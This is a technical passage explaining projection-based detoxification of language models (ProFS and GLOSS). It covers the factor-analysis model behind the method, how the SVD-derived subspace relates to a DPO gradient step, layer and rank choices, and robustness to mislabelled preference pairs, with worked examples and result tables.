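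The differences are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The topic cancels because each toxic text has the same third coordinate as its partner. The first difference has a 1 in its first coordinate because the first toxic text contains more common words than its partner. The mean of the acceptable embeddings is (2, 0, 0), so centring sets the first coordinate of each difference to zero, leaving (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

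For a direction (a, b, c) of length 1, the sum of squared dot products with these two rows is (2b)² + b² = 5b², which is largest when b is 1 or −1. The direction is therefore (0, 1, 0), with a singular value of √5, or about 2.24. P has a single 1 in the middle of its diagonal, so I − P has the diagonal (1, 0, 1). Multiplying the weight matrix by I − P sets its second row to zero.

Suppose a block has two value vectors, (1, 3, 0) and (0, −2, 4), and the toxic direction lies along the second coordinate. The edit sets that coordinate to zero, leaving (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4). If an input activates the vectors with coefficients 1 and 0.5, the block adds (1, 2, 2) to the embedding before the edit and (1, 0, 2) after it.

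With coefficients of 0.5 and 1, the original block adds (0.5, −0.5, 4), which pushes slightly against toxicity, while the edited block adds (0.5, 0, 4). A projection removes everything along the toxicity direction, including contributions that reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues found that roughly half of a model's neurons push against toxicity, so this is not rare. The edit reduces toxicity only if the blocks it changes were, on balance, adding to it.

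The example also shows what happens when centring is skipped or uses the wrong μ. Without centring, the strongest direction in the differences is about (0.38, 0.92, 0), a mixture of toxicity and common words. Removing that direction turns a harmless value vector of (2, 0, 1) into (1.71, −0.71, 1). If k is 2, the edit removes the first two coordinates entirely, and the model can no longer write common words. If μ is the mean of the differences, the strongest direction is about (0.95, −0.32, 0), which is nearly the common-word axis, and the edit leaves 90% of the toxic coordinate in place.

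### The factor model behind the method

Uppaal and colleagues justify these steps with factor analysis, a statistical technique that explains many measured numbers by a few hidden ones. They assume that the embeddings of pair i, at any given layer, are sums of a few parts:

x_tox = a_tox μ + B f_i + C h_i + u_tox

x_ok = a_ok μ + C h_i + u_ok

The first term is the common-word part, and a_tox and a_ok set its size. B is a d by k matrix whose columns are the toxic directions, and the k numbers in f_i give the amount of each in this pair. C and h_i do the same for context, the topic and content that both texts share. The last term, u, is random noise. In the three-dimensional example, the toxic embedding (3, 2, 1) is 1.5 times μ plus a toxic part of (0, 2, 0) and a context part of (0, 0, 1), with no noise.

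Each step of the algorithm removes one of these parts. Subtracting x_ok from x_tox cancels the context, and multiplying by I − P_μ cancels the common words:

(I − P_μ)(x_tox − x_ok) = B* f_i + g_i

Here B* = (I − P_μ)B is the toxic matrix without its component along μ, and g_i is the difference between the two noise terms, also without that component. Stacking all N pairs gives

T = F(B*)ᵀ + G

where the rows of F are the f_i and the rows of G are the g_i. The first term has a rank of at most k. If there were no noise and the pairs covered all k toxic directions, the first k singular vectors of T would span exactly the columns of B*. With noise, SVD still gives the closest approximation of rank k to the whole matrix, which should be near the toxic part as long as the noise is small. The same model underlies the argument that the edit resembles a single, denoised step of DPO.

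The model's assumptions, as Duan and colleagues state them, are fairly strong: the toxic, context and common-word directions must be perpendicular to one another, the hidden factors must be independent, and both texts in a pair must have the same context part. The model also uses a single μ for both kinds of text, a simplification that is easy to check. In GPT-2 medium, the mean toxic and mean acceptable embeddings point in almost the same direction at every layer.

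The assumption of a shared context fits the data less well. If the context cancelled, T would contain only toxicity and noise. But when Uppaal and colleagues read the singular vectors of GPT-2's layer 14 as tokens, only the first two were toxic. The first gives obscenities, and the second gives "damn", "really", "kinda" and "stupid". The third and fourth reflect topics. The third gives "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth gives "nation", "globalization" and "empire". The method still works because the toxic differences are stronger than the differences in topic. The second vector also includes words that are informal but not offensive, so removing it may make a model's style more formal.

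### How close the estimate comes

Noise tilts the directions that SVD finds away from the true ones. Uppaal and colleagues bound the error with a standard result on how singular vectors respond to disturbance:

‖P − P_B*‖ ≤ C_k ‖G‖ / σ_k(F(B*)ᵀ)

P_B* is the projection onto the true centred toxic subspace, and P is ProFS's estimate of it. The double bars denote the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. For two subspaces of the same dimension, the left-hand side is the sine of the largest angle between them. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if the estimate misses some toxic direction completely. On the right, C_k is a constant and σ_k is the k-th singular value of the toxic part, which measures the strength of the weakest toxic direction. The error is therefore small when the noise is weak compared with that direction.

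If the second toxic embedding in the three-dimensional example is changed from (2, 1, −1) to (2, 1, −0.5), the topics no longer match exactly. The centred differences become (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5), and the direction found tilts by about 6 degrees towards the topic axis. If the toxic coordinates were also half as large, the same mismatch would tilt it by about 13 degrees.

Using more pairs improves the edit, but the gains shrink. For a single toxic direction and independent Gaussian noise, the bound is proportional to 1/√N + 1/√d. In GPT-2 medium, where d is 1,024, that sum is 0.17 for 50 pairs, 0.076 for 500 and 0.063 for 1,000, and it can't fall below 0.031 with any number of pairs. Measured toxicity levels off similarly. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 30.64 after an edit based on 50 pairs, 26.83 with 500 and 26.62 with 1,000. Uppaal and colleagues also found that projections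 computed from different random samples of pairs were very similar, while a random matrix had almost no overlap with them.

The bound covers only random noise. If the toxic texts also differ from the acceptable ones in some consistent way, such as being more informal, that difference accumulates across pairs as toxicity does, and more data will only make the method remove it more accurately. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) list the quality of the contrasting examples as a main weakness of such methods. The remedy is to vary the pairs in everything except toxicity and to read the token list of each direction before removing it.

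### What happens without centring

Uppaal and colleagues tested the centring step by editing GPT-2 medium with and without it, using 500 pairs and averaging over three random samples. The unedited model has a toxicity of 48.00 and a perplexity of 29.70.

With centring, toxicity fell to 26.83 and perplexity rose to 32.50. Without it, toxicity fell much further, to 9.91, but this was a by-product of damage to the model, whose perplexity rose to 94.89. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", this model continued with "urchin" and what looks like an invented Latin species name. Another of its outputs broke down into repeated fragments of code.

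The cause is the same as in the three-dimensional example. Uppaal and colleagues state that μ practically coincides with the strongest direction in the uncentred differences, so with k = 2, one of the two directions removed would be the one for commas, "and" and "the". A very large drop in toxicity is therefore a reason to check perplexity and read some output before concluding that the edit worked.

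### How many directions to remove

The number k sets how much the edit removes. If k is too small, some toxic directions remain and the toxicity score barely changes. A larger k removes more of them, but too large a value also removes topics and style, and perplexity or scores on general tests get worse. Uppaal and colleagues chose k = 2 for GPT-2 medium and k = 10 for the four larger models, which have 6 to 7 billion parameters. Both values are only about 0.2% of the embedding's dimensions.

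The traditional way to choose such a number is to plot the singular values in descending order and find where the curve levels off. This is subjective and known to be inaccurate in high dimensions. Uppaal and colleagues instead applied a statistical estimator called ScreeNot to 50 pairs, layer by layer, with an upper limit of 10. It most often returned 2 or 3, and sometimes 4 or 5. But ScreeNot estimates the rank that best approximates the whole matrix, not the number of toxic directions, so they used its estimates only to narrow the range and chose the final value by cross-validation.

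Using a single k for the whole model is a compromise. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the third direction represents a topic, so k = 2 is the right choice. In layer 16, the third direction is still toxic, with tokens about sexual violence, and k = 2 leaves it in. Raising k to 3 would remove it, but would also remove the topic direction from layer 14. Uppaal and colleagues needed a larger k when they applied the method to a dataset about harmlessness in general. They attributed this to the behaviour being more complex than toxic wording.

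### Which layers to edit

The paper is inconsistent about where the edit starts. The main text gives the starting layer as 11 for GPT-2 and GPT-J and 15 for the other models, but the appendix lists the edited layers as 15 to 24 for GPT-2, 10 to 28 for GPT-J and 20 to 32 for the rest. The appendix seems to be right, at least for GPT-2, because the test of different layer ranges reproduces the paper's headline result only for layers 15 to 24.

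| Layers edited in GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 1–24 | 49.80 | 46.25 |
| 1–10 | 74.63 | 38.41 |
| 5–15 | 44.81 | 30.06 |
| 10–20 | 32.04 | 30.37 |
| 15–24 | 26.83 | 32.50 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model far more toxic and less fluent, and editing all 24 cancelled the whole benefit. Uppaal and colleagues explain the choice of later layers by earlier findings that lower layers handle shallow features of text and higher layers handle meaning. Duan and colleagues give more direct evidence, having found that the strongest direction in GPT-2's first layer gives non-toxic tokens such as "Painter" and "proper". They add a factor to the model for how strongly each layer expresses toxicity. Where that factor is close to zero, noise dominates the differences, and the edit removes whichever directions are strongest, whether or not they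 relate to toxicity. This accounts for the loss of fluency but doesn't fully explain the rise in toxicity. The removed directions may have been suppressing it.

Uppaal and colleagues conclude that editing the higher layers is the best way to reduce toxicity while preserving ability. The table supports the claim about toxicity more clearly than the claim about ability. Editing layers 10 to 20 raised perplexity by only 0.67 points, compared with 2.80 for layers 15 to 24, and achieved about three quarters of the reduction in toxicity. Part of the larger increase may come from the very last layers. Duan and colleagues found that the strongest direction in GPT-2's last layer gives "and", "the" and "a", and that the one in the layer before it gives single letters. A developer who cares more about fluency than about the last few points of toxicity could reasonably stop the edit at an earlier layer.

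Starting around the middle layer seems to be a workable default for other models. Duan and colleagues ran ProFS on newer models with k = 10, editing layers 15 to 32 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 20 to 42 of Gemma-2-9B. They also varied the starting layer for their own method, GLOSS, which pools the directions from all layers into one shared subspace. Starting early sharply reduced Qwen3-14B's toxicity but made its perplexity much worse. Toxicity therefore moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, while perplexity got much worse in both, so perplexity is the more dependable sign that an edit has begun too early.

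### What the edit leaves in place

DPO lowers a neuron's contribution to toxicity, m_i (v_i · u), mostly by lowering the coefficient m_i, which a different input can raise again. ProFS makes v_i · u zero for every direction u that it removes, so the contribution is zero whatever the coefficient. No prompt can undo this in the edited blocks, but further training of their value matrices could.

This guarantee covers only what the edited blocks add to the toxic coordinate, and they do not erase what is already there. In the three-dimensional example, an embedding with a toxic coordinate of 1 still has it after passing through the edited block. That value could have come from the prompt, an earlier layer or an attention block, none of which the edit changes. More than half of GPT-2's measured toxicity remained after the edit. A version of Mistral-7B that Uppaal and colleagues had edited for toxicity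 could still explain the history of an obscene word, using the word itself. That is desirable in a dictionary entry, but it shows that the edit had not deleted the vocabulary.

Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge both main limits. They describe such methods as "highly sensitive to the selection of singular vectors" and warn that a poor selection can drastically reduce a model's abilities. They also note that their analysis and method cover only the feed-forward blocks, and leave attention to future work.

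Other researchers mostly agree on the first point. Si and colleagues, who survey training-free methods, say that edits to weights and activations often need non-trivial tuning, including the choice of layers. They did not test ProFS because their definition of safety excludes toxic wording. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) say the method is sensitive to noise and layer choice because toxicity is encoded unevenly across the network.

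Singh and colleagues also object that directions found by comparing embeddings may predict toxicity without causing it. They propose finding directions from gradients instead, which measure how the probability of a toxic word responds to small changes in the last layer's embedding. The objection is reasonable before the edit, when the only evidence is a correlation. But the edit is an intervention, so the fall in toxicity after it is causal evidence about the subspace as a whole. It is weaker evidence about any single direction, since with k = 10 the effect could come from removing three or four directions, while removing the rest only reduces fluency. Removing the directions one at a time, and measuring toxicity and perplexity after each, would show which ones are worth removing.

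## Why the edit resembles one step of DPO

ProFS computes a projection and DPO trains by gradient descent, but both can start from the same preference pairs. Uppaal and colleagues argue that the ProFS edit is a "denoised" version of a single DPO step. If so, one matrix factorisation directly gives what DPO can only approximate by averaging over many noisy pairs. The argument rests on a derivation in a simplified model and two experiments on real models.

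### The gradient at the first step

Let m be a pair's margin, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is fixed, so the chain rule, which *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) writes out step by step, gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_ok|x) − ∇log π(y_tox|x)]

where y_ok is the acceptable text, y_tox is the toxic one, and ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to the weights. Before training, m is 0 and σ(−m) is ½ for every pair. The first step therefore gives all pairs equal weight.

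To find out what the brackets contain, Uppaal and colleagues replace the transformer with a much simpler model. A single matrix W transforms the embedding x of the text so far, and the score of the next token y is the dot product of the result with that token's output vector e_y:

π(y|x) = exp(e_y · Wx) / Z(x)

The derivative of e_y · Wx with respect to W is the matrix e_y xᵀ. Leaving Z(x) aside for the moment, the gradient over N pairs is

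G = −(β/2N) × the sum over pairs of (e_ok x_okᵀ − e_tox x_toxᵀ)

Here e_ok and e_tox are the output vectors of the next token in each text. The paper has β where this formula has β/2, and its appendix puts the toxic text in the preferred position. These errors affect the size and sign of G but not the directions it contains.

If both texts continued with the same token, with output vector e, each term would be e(x_ok − x_tox)ᵀ. Its right-hand factor is the embedding difference that ProFS uses as a row of T_0, with the sign reversed. Uppaal and colleagues write the gradient in this form in their later essay. In general the tokens differ, and substituting the factor model from the previous section gives four parts:

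e_ok x_okᵀ − e_tox x_toxᵀ = (a_ok e_ok − a_tox e_tox)μᵀ − e_tox(B f_i)ᵀ + (e_ok − e_tox)(C h_i)ᵀ + noise

The second part contains the toxic directions B. It lowers the model's score for the toxic token when the embedding has a toxic component. The other parts concern common words, context and noise. ProFS handles each of these in a separate step, while a DPO step includes them all. Context is a particular problem for DPO because it is multiplied by a different output vector for each of the two texts, so it does not cancel.

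### Averaging and SVD

Averaging over N pairs reduces random noise in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 8 pairs to 128 cuts it to a quarter. The remaining noise is still spread over every direction in the gradient. SVD also benefits from more pairs, but it then discards everything outside the k strongest directions. With k = 2 in GPT-2 medium, this denoises the edit by removing the noise in 1,022 of the 1,024 dimensions.

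SVD is not always better than averaging at finding a direction. In the earlier three-dimensional example with mismatched topics, the centred differences were (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5). SVD's direction was about 6 degrees from the toxic axis, and the average was about 9 degrees from it. SVD does better here because it gives more weight to the larger difference, which has no topic mismatch. If the mismatch is in the larger difference instead, as in (0, 2, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), SVD is off by 11 degrees and the average is still off by 9.

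Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a more general reason for caution. They prove that, of all single vectors, the mean difference brings unwanted embeddings closest to their wanted partners, measured by average squared distance. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, the mean difference gave higher multiple-choice accuracy on all seven than principal component analysis (PCA), a relative of SVD. For refusal, the mean difference reached 90% and PCA 64%.

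Im and Li's result applies only partly to ProFS. PCA subtracts the average difference before finding directions, which discards the shift that all the pairs share. If every difference were the same vector, PCA would find no direction, whereas the SVD in ProFS would return that vector's direction. They also tested steering rather than projection. Still, their work suggests that the advantage of ProFS over DPO comes less from SVD than from keeping a few directions and dropping the rest. One could do the same to the DPO gradient by averaging it and keeping only its strongest directions.

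### Where the derivation falls short

The formula for G left out Z(x), the normalising sum. Its contribution to the gradient of log π(y|x) is −ē(x)xᵀ, where ē(x) is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives their tokens. Uppaal and colleagues state in their appendix that these contributions cancel between the two texts. They do cancel if x_ok and x_tox are the same embedding, but then the embedding difference is zero as well, and all that remains is

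(e_ok − e_tox)xᵀ

The appendix runs into exactly this case. For simplicity it considers continuations of one token, and both continuations follow the same prompt.

In longer texts, the outcome depends on the position. As long as the two texts share the same tokens, their contributions cancel completely, as *TAB-PO* (2026) points out. At the first token where they differ, the formula above holds exactly, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, also note. After that point the embeddings differ too, and the normalising terms no longer cancel. If r_ok = e_ok − ē(x_ok), and r_tox is defined in the same way, each later position contributes a term of the form r_ok x_okᵀ − r_tox x_toxᵀ. When both texts have a token at that position, this equals

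½(r_ok + r_tox)(x_ok − x_tox)ᵀ + ½(r_ok − r_tox)(x_ok + x_tox)ᵀ

So the DPO gradient includes embedding differences, but only from later tokens, and it also has a second term that doesn't contain them. The claim that both methods use embedding differences therefore holds only in this weaker sense.

The other gap is the side on which the toxic directions appear. In G they are on the right, where they affect how W processes a toxic input, whereas the edit multiplies W by I − P from the left, which changes W's output. For example, suppose the second of two coordinates is the toxic one and W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The left-hand edit (I − P)W sets the second row to zero, which removes the toxic component from every output. The right-hand edit W(I − P) sets the second column to zero, so the toxic component of the input no longer affects the output. Given the harmless input (1, 0), the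 left-hand version produces (1, 0), while the right-hand version produces (1, 3), leaving the toxic component of the output unchanged.

The appendix does not close this gap. It notes that the gradient contains B, suggests that a better estimate of B would allow a cleaner removal, and then gives (I − P)W as the way to do it. But the derivation as written supports W(I − P). That product is undefined for a real value matrix, which in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, while P is 1,024 by 1,024. A value matrix also takes the coefficients m_i as input instead of an embedding, so its gradient contains coefficients in place of x_ok and x_tox.

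A better argument starts from the left-hand factors. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) show that when the model chooses between two tokens, the DPO gradient with respect to the final embedding points along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. If we ignore the final normalisation layer, the gradient of the last value matrix therefore has e_ok − e_tox as its left-hand factor at the point where the texts diverge. The strongest directions that ProFS finds have large dot products with the output vectors of obscenities, as their token lists show. When the toxic token is an obscenity, P should therefore contain a good part of e_tox, so a DPO step and the edit act on the same output directions.

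This argument relies on an observed overlap between two kinds of vector, so it is not a proof. Raina and colleagues go further and claim that DPO shifts embeddings in roughly one direction regardless of the prompt. As Jafari and colleagues point out, this claim doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the direction changes with each pair of tokens.

### How much of the gradient lies in the toxic subspace

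The first experiment measured the overlap. Uppaal and colleagues computed the first-step DPO gradient of each layer's value matrix from 8, 32 and 128 pairs, and then the share

‖PG‖ / ‖G‖

where P is ProFS's projection for that layer and the double bars here mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The share is 1 if every column of G lies in the toxic subspace and 0 if they are all perpendicular to it. For comparison, they replaced G with random matrices and averaged over ten draws.

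The DPO gradients overlapped with the toxic subspace far more than the random matrices did. The overlap was greater in later layers and grew with the number of pairs, as expected if averaging gradually removes noise. P multiplies G from the left, so the test examines the side of the matrix that the edit changes, which the derivation does not cover. The test is therefore the best evidence for a connection between the edit and DPO.

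The random baseline is a weak comparison, however, because gradients in a language model are not spread evenly over all directions. For GPT-2 medium with k = 2, the expected share for a random matrix is about √(2/1,024), or 0.04, and the gradient of an unrelated preference might also exceed that. Comparing the toxic gradient with one from pairs about spelling, for example, would be more informative. The share is also a ratio of lengths, which makes the overlap look larger than a ratio of squares would. A share of 0.3 means the subspace accounts for 9% of the gradient's squared size.

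The share also ignores sign. If a value vector has a toxic component of 3, the edit changes it by −3. A DPO step might change it by −0.01 or +0.01, and the share would be the same in both cases. To show that the two methods move the weights the same way, one would have to compare the DPO step, −G, with the edit's change, −PW, entry by entry. The essay's claim that with enough data both methods move the weights "in almost the same direction" is stronger than this experiment supports.

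### Layer-by-layer effects

The second experiment compared how DPO and ProFS change the output of GPT-2 medium. Uppaal and colleagues replaced layers 11 to L with those from a fully trained DPO model and recorded how the probabilities of the most affected tokens changed as L rose from 11 to 24. They then did the same with ProFS.

Both methods made toxic tokens less likely and frequent tokens more likely, and each extra layer added to the effect. ProFS had stronger effects in the later layers. For both methods, the effects of replacing or editing one layer at a time added up to nearly the effect of changing all the layers together. This matters because the derivation treats each layer separately and would be of little use if the layers interacted strongly.

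The similarity in token probabilities is weaker evidence, because any method that reduces toxicity has to make toxic tokens less likely and therefore other tokens more likely. The two methods can do this in different ways. DPO spreads its effect over very many neurons, as Yang and colleagues found, while ProFS deletes whole components from the value vectors. A sharper test would be to undo only the part of a DPO-trained model's weight change that lies in the toxic subspace and measure how much of the toxicity returns.

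### After the first step

DPO training takes many steps, and after the first one it gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. With the invented probabilities from the introduction to DPO, the weight σ(−m) falls from 0.5 to 0.455 if β = 0.1, and to 0.143 if β = 1.

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) added up these weights over training on 1,000 pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, the top 10% would hold 10% of the total. After one epoch (a full pass through the data), they held about 12% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. After three epochs, they held 52% and 44%. The share rose much more slowly in GPT-2 medium, from 11% after one epoch to 32% after 100.

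Treating DPO as an average over pairs is therefore reasonable early in training, and for longer in GPT-2 than in the larger models. Later, a minority of difficult pairs has much more influence. Sasaki and Sato explain this concentration with a linear approximation that they say may not hold throughout the training of large models, but the weights come from actual training runs.

### Wrong labels

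Preference data often contain pairs with the labels the wrong way round. Swapping the labels of pair i turns its row t_i in the matrix of differences into −t_i. The directions that SVD finds are the eigenvectors of

TᵀT = t_1 t_1ᵀ + t_2 t_2ᵀ + … + t_N t_Nᵀ

and (−t_i)(−t_i)ᵀ is the same matrix as t_i t_iᵀ. The swap makes no difference to the result, provided the centring step uses the same μ.

In DPO's first step, a mislabelled pair contributes with the opposite sign and cancels out a correct one. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong at random, the useful part of the average shrinks to 1 − 2p of its original size, which is zero when half the labels are wrong.

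Uppaal and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs. The unmodified model's toxicity was 48.00. The table's third column is calculated from their toxicity scores, and the fourth is the 1 − 2p prediction.

| Labels flipped | Toxicity after DPO | DPO's reduction that remains | Predicted from the first step | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61 | 100% | 100% | 26.83 |
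| 10% | 42.08 | 57% | 80% | 26.50 |
| 20% | 44.61 | 33% | 60% | 26.71 |
| 30% | 45.84 | 21% | 40% | 26.81 |
| 40% | 47.98 | 0% | 20% | 27.31 |
| 50% | 51.40 | −33% | 0% | 28.15 |

Mislabelled pairs barely affected ProFS, and its perplexity stayed at about 32. DPO lost its whole benefit when 40% of pairs were mislabelled, and it made the model more toxic at 50%. This decline was faster than expected from DPO's first step. That expectation is rough, because toxicity need not fall in proportion to the size of the gradient, but the gap is consistent with how DPO reweights pairs during training. As training continues, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, which are likely to include mislabelled ones. Conflicting labels may also have triggered early stopping sooner.

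The comparison is with standard DPO, and a variant designed for noisy data, such as the one in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), might have held up better. Wu, Xie and colleagues distinguish pairs in the wrong order from data points of poor quality. The invariance of ProFS protects it only against wrongly ordered pairs. A pair whose texts differ in topic but not in toxicity adds a misleading row whichever way it is labelled.

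Uppaal and colleagues also tested two other detoxification methods under noise. For DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities with an expert and an "anti-expert" model, they swapped the two models, and toxicity rose from 13.87 to 88. For Toxification Reversal, which steers activations inside the attention blocks, they swapped the positive and negative prompts, and toxicity rose from 27.94 to 54.86. These tests aren't equivalent to the ProFS test, because both swaps completely reverse the method's inputs, while ProFS had only half its labels flipped. Flipping all the labels would not have been a harder test for ProFS, because it would produce the original edit again as long as μ stayed the same.

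### What the edit does not learn from the labels

With half the labels flipped at random, the labels contain no information about which text in each pair is toxic. ProFS still works, so it finds how the two texts differ, not which one people prefer. A developer who knows that one text in each pair is toxic, but not which one, could still compute nearly the same edit by using the mean of all the texts as μ.

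Nothing in the SVD stops the edit from removing something desirable. This risk doesn't appear in the factor model, which assumes that only the rejected text has the extra component B f_i. The assumption suits toxicity, which the rejected text contains and the preferred text lacks. But if the pairs contrasted polite answers with neutral ones, the extra component would be politeness, and ProFS would remove it even if the labels marked the polite answers as better. DPO would move the model towards politeness or away from it, depending on the labels.

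Labels affect ProFS in one place, the mean μ of the texts marked as acceptable. In the three-dimensional example, flipping the first pair replaces the acceptable embedding (2, 0, 1) with the toxic one (3, 2, 1), so μ moves from (2, 0, 0) to (2.5, 1, 0). Centring now removes part of the toxic coordinate along with the common words. The direction SVD finds must be perpendicular to the new mean, so it becomes (−0.37, 0.93, 0), about 22 degrees from the toxic axis. Removing this direction takes away only 86% of the toxic coordinate of the value vector (0, 1, 0) and turns the harmless vector (1, 0, 0) into (0.86, 0.34, 0), which is slightly toxic.

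The effect is large here because the toxic and acceptable means are 31 degrees apart. In GPT-2 medium, the two means point in almost the same direction, so flipping labels hardly moves μ. ProFS's toxicity score rose by 1.3 points when the share of flipped labels went from 0% to 50%, a change within the variation between runs.

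## Choosing which directions to remove

ProFS removes the k strongest directions it finds in each layer, whatever they encode. Duan and colleagues argue that in many layers those directions have little to do with toxicity. Their method, GLOSS, checks each direction before removing it. Other researchers doubt that safety more broadly lies along removable directions.

### Why switching off toxic vectors does little

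A simpler edit would be to find the toxic value vectors and suppress them. Duan and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 medium and Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B. They trained a toxicity probe on each model, ranked the value vectors by their similarity to it, and set the coefficients of the top 500 to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that toxicity in GPT-2 sometimes rebounded as the researchers suppressed more vectors.

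The proposed explanation for this is recombination, in which value vectors that don't look toxic individually add up to a toxic output. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, the second of which represents toxicity, and a block has the value vectors (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3). Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the toxic direction, so neither would rank as a toxic vector. But if an input activates both with a coefficient of 1, the block adds (0, 0.6), which is purely toxic.

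A harmless-looking vector can also promote harmful words when its coefficient is negative. One vector in layer 10 of GPT-2 promotes "stabilized" and "helps" when its coefficient is positive, and obscenities when it is negative. No coefficient in GPT-2 falls below about −0.17, so this effect matters only when summed over many vectors. Qwen3's feed-forward block has a third matrix, which makes each coefficient the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. These coefficients can be strongly negative, so a single vector can have a large effect with either sign.

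The experiment shows that the model can be toxic without those 500 vectors, which make up about 0.5% of GPT-2's total. This could be because the other vectors recombine to replace them, or because the 500 contributed little in the first place, as the patching results of Yang and colleagues suggest. In either case, projection is the better edit, because no combination of the edited vectors can bring the toxic component back. In the example, projection turns the two vectors into (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

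### Noise in the layer-by-layer search

Duan and colleagues found that the strongest directions in the first and last layers of Qwen3-0.6B, like those in GPT-2, are not toxic. When read as tokens, the first layer's directions give "selected" and "message", and the last layer's give "Conference" and "Historic". Those in layers 21 and 22 give obscenities. Layer 7 gives a mixture of obscenities and informal words, but layer 12 gives "ratified" and fragments of "municipal" and "international". Choosing a starting layer, as ProFS does, therefore can't exclude all the noise.

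Duan and colleagues propose that all layers of a model share a single toxic subspace, so clear directions from some layers can be used in all of them. This is plausible because every block adds to the same embedding. Some pairs of neighbouring layers, such as 13 and 14 in GPT-2, have almost identical toxic directions, but other pairs differ.

Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They took the average embedding of ordinary text at the first and last layers, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and read the result as tokens. The highest-scoring tokens were obscenities. But adding two embeddings also adds their token scores, so a large enough multiple of a direction that promotes obscenities will put them at the top at any layer. The test therefore does not show that the first or last layer uses that direction.

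### How GLOSS builds its subspace

Like ProFS, GLOSS starts with 500 preference pairs, builds a centred matrix of differences at each layer and applies SVD. It records the feed-forward block's output instead of the whole embedding, which suits an edit that changes only that output. It then puts the k strongest directions from every layer into one pool of candidates.

Each candidate gets a score. GLOSS reads the direction v as a list of tokens, takes the top m, and calculates the share that appear in a list of bad words published with RealToxicityPrompts:

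score(v) = (number of the top m tokens on the list) / m

It keeps the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold τ, which is the mean of all the scores plus α standard deviations, where α is 1 or 2 depending on the model. For example, if the scores had a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, α = 2 would give a threshold of 0.25. With m = 20, a direction would then need at least six listed words among its top tokens to be kept.

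The remaining directions overlap heavily, so GLOSS condenses them with principal component analysis, keeping the fewest components that explain 75% or 80% of their variance. These components define P, and the edit replaces W with (I − P)W, using the same P in every edited layer.

SVD doesn't determine the sign of a direction, so it may return −v, whose top tokens are the ones that v suppresses. Scoring both ends of each direction avoids missing toxic ones. Ordinary PCA also subtracts the average of the directions, which may remove exactly what they share. For example, if the surviving directions are (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96), with toxicity again as the second coordinate, their average is (0, 0.96). Subtracting it leaves only their difference along the first axis, so PCA returns that harmless axis. Applying SVD without subtracting the average returns the toxic axis, which explains 92%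 of the directions' total squared length.

The resulting subspaces are small, from 5 of 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J to 14 of 5,120 in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-8B, toxicity fell from 0.452 to 0.428 with 50 pairs and to 0.253 with 500, and adding more pairs barely changed it. Pooling directions across layers therefore does not make the method work with very few examples.

### Testing the ranking and the directions

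Duan and colleagues ran GLOSS without its ranking step, and also with a random subspace of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic subspace, in place of its own. Each cell of the table gives toxicity on the challenge prompts, then perplexity.

| Model | Unedited | GLOSS | Without ranking | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 / 11.85 | 0.262 / 14.03 | 0.283 / 14.32 | 0.473 / 14.24 |
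| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.60 | 0.253 / 11.38 | 0.298 / 15.24 | 0.462 / 13.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.67 | 0.214 / 10.14 | 0.248 / 10.37 | 0.473 / 10.32 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 / 13.24 | 0.283 / 14.27 | 0.304 / 14.57 | 0.458 / 14.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.71 | 0.245 / 11.16 | 0.305 / 12.47 | 0.413 / 12.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 / 15.76 | 0.228 / 17.37 | 0.267 / 17.65 | 0.414 / 17.57 |

Removing random directions hardly changed toxicity, so the effect depends on which directions the edit removes. However, random removal raised perplexity more than GLOSS did in all six models. In Qwen3-8B, eight random directions out of 4,096 should carry about 0.2% of a block's output, yet removing them raised perplexity by 3.2 points, four times as much as removing the toxic ones. The factor model does not predict this result, which needs replication.

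Without ranking, GLOSS kept between 67% and 90% of its reduction in toxicity, so most of the reduction comes from the contrast between toxic and acceptable text. With ranking, GLOSS left all six models less toxic than either ProFS or DPO did, but without it, GLOSS did worse than ProFS on four of them. Sharing one subspace across layers is therefore not clearly an improvement in itself. A version of ProFS that ranked the directions within each layer might do as well as GLOSS, and would be a useful comparison.

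### What a word list misses

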